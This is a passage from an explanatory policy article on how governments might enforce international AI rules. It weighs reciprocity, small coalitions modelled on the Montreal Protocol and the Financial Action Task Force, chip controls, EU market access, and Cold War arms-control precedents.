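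Any limits the two governments adopt would probably depend on reciprocity, with each complying only while the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth $3 billion a year to each country, and either would abandon it on discovering a breach. A government that gained $10 billion by cheating would lose more than that before the end of the fourth year. Reciprocity could work without a court or a Council vote, but it would fail if one government thought cheating would give it an unbeatable lead within three years.

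### A small group or everyone

The states that hold these levers could act without waiting for the rest of the UN. The Montreal Protocol began this way, with only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signing it on the first day. It took effect less than sixteen months later. This required eleven ratifications, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled.

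A similar rule for AI could count computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. On those figures, a small group of countries could have met a two-thirds rule without China or most other countries, but not without the United States, which most dislikes the idea.

Small groups can also press outsiders to comply. The Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. Blacklisting makes banks wary of a country and raises the cost of doing business there. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.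 It decides by consensus, and some other members have close ties with Moscow.

Countries have good reason to resent rules they did not help write. The November chip rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because the United States fears that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Singapore had signed the appeal for a new AI institution less than two months earlier. The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries that month. Asked about the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service.

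China is open to talks on AI outside the UN. In September its foreign ministry said that China would keep talking to the United States about AI as well as working through the UN, Xinhua reported. China seems to object mainly to groups that leave it out.

Countries that refuse the rules can weaken enforcement by hosting data centres for a banned developer or reselling chips. China could also supply them with its own chips. A universal forum would reduce this risk, but it would give a vote to many states that have no means of enforcing the rules. A small group with open terms looks like a better start. Any country that met a published standard would get access to chips and markets, whatever its politics. The Montreal Protocol took almost the same approach when it exempted outsiders that complied. The test for such a group would be whether the United States would let China qualify.

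### If a leading power objects

Sceptics argue that these levers don't matter as long as the United States or China opposes a rule. Each can retaliate against anyone who tries to punish it, and the United States controls much of the equipment that others would need to withhold. The levers do work much better against some developers than others.

| Lever | Developer in a small state | Chinese developer | American developer |
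|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on trade with non-members | Strong | Costly to both sides | Very costly to those imposing it |
| Chips and equipment | Strong | Weaker as Chinese chips improve | Almost none |
| Access to the EU market | Strong if it sells there | Strong only if it sells there | Fines, and in theory exclusion |
| US-China agreement | Strong if both agree | Depends on reciprocity | Depends on reciprocity |

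Great powers sometimes give way when a penalty falls on people their leaders care about. In 2003 the EU won the right to impose tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods in response to President George W. Bush's steel tariffs. It chose products from states that Bush needed in the 2004 election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. But he had kept them for almost two years, and steel mattered far less to American power than AI does now.

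Arms control provides a closer example. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was torn down, and in 1989 the Soviet government agreed to do so and admitted the violation. No court or Council vote was involved. The Soviet Union wanted the new treaty more than the radar, but it took six years to agree, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

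A leading power can also object to an international regulator and still let others enforce rules on its companies. The United States has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from answering the European Commission's questions. Both companies want European customers, whatever their government thinks of the AI Act.

Governments should start building an enforcement system now, even though the sceptics are right about the most ambitious rules. No outsider could force the United States or China to stop a training run it considered vital to its security. But positions on AI can change quickly, as the American one has since 2024, and a government that changed its mind would find it easier to join a working system than to build one during a crisis. Governments could also agree on automatic penalties before anyone knows whose developer will break the rules first, as the parties to the Iran nuclear deal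 did with the snapback of sanctions.
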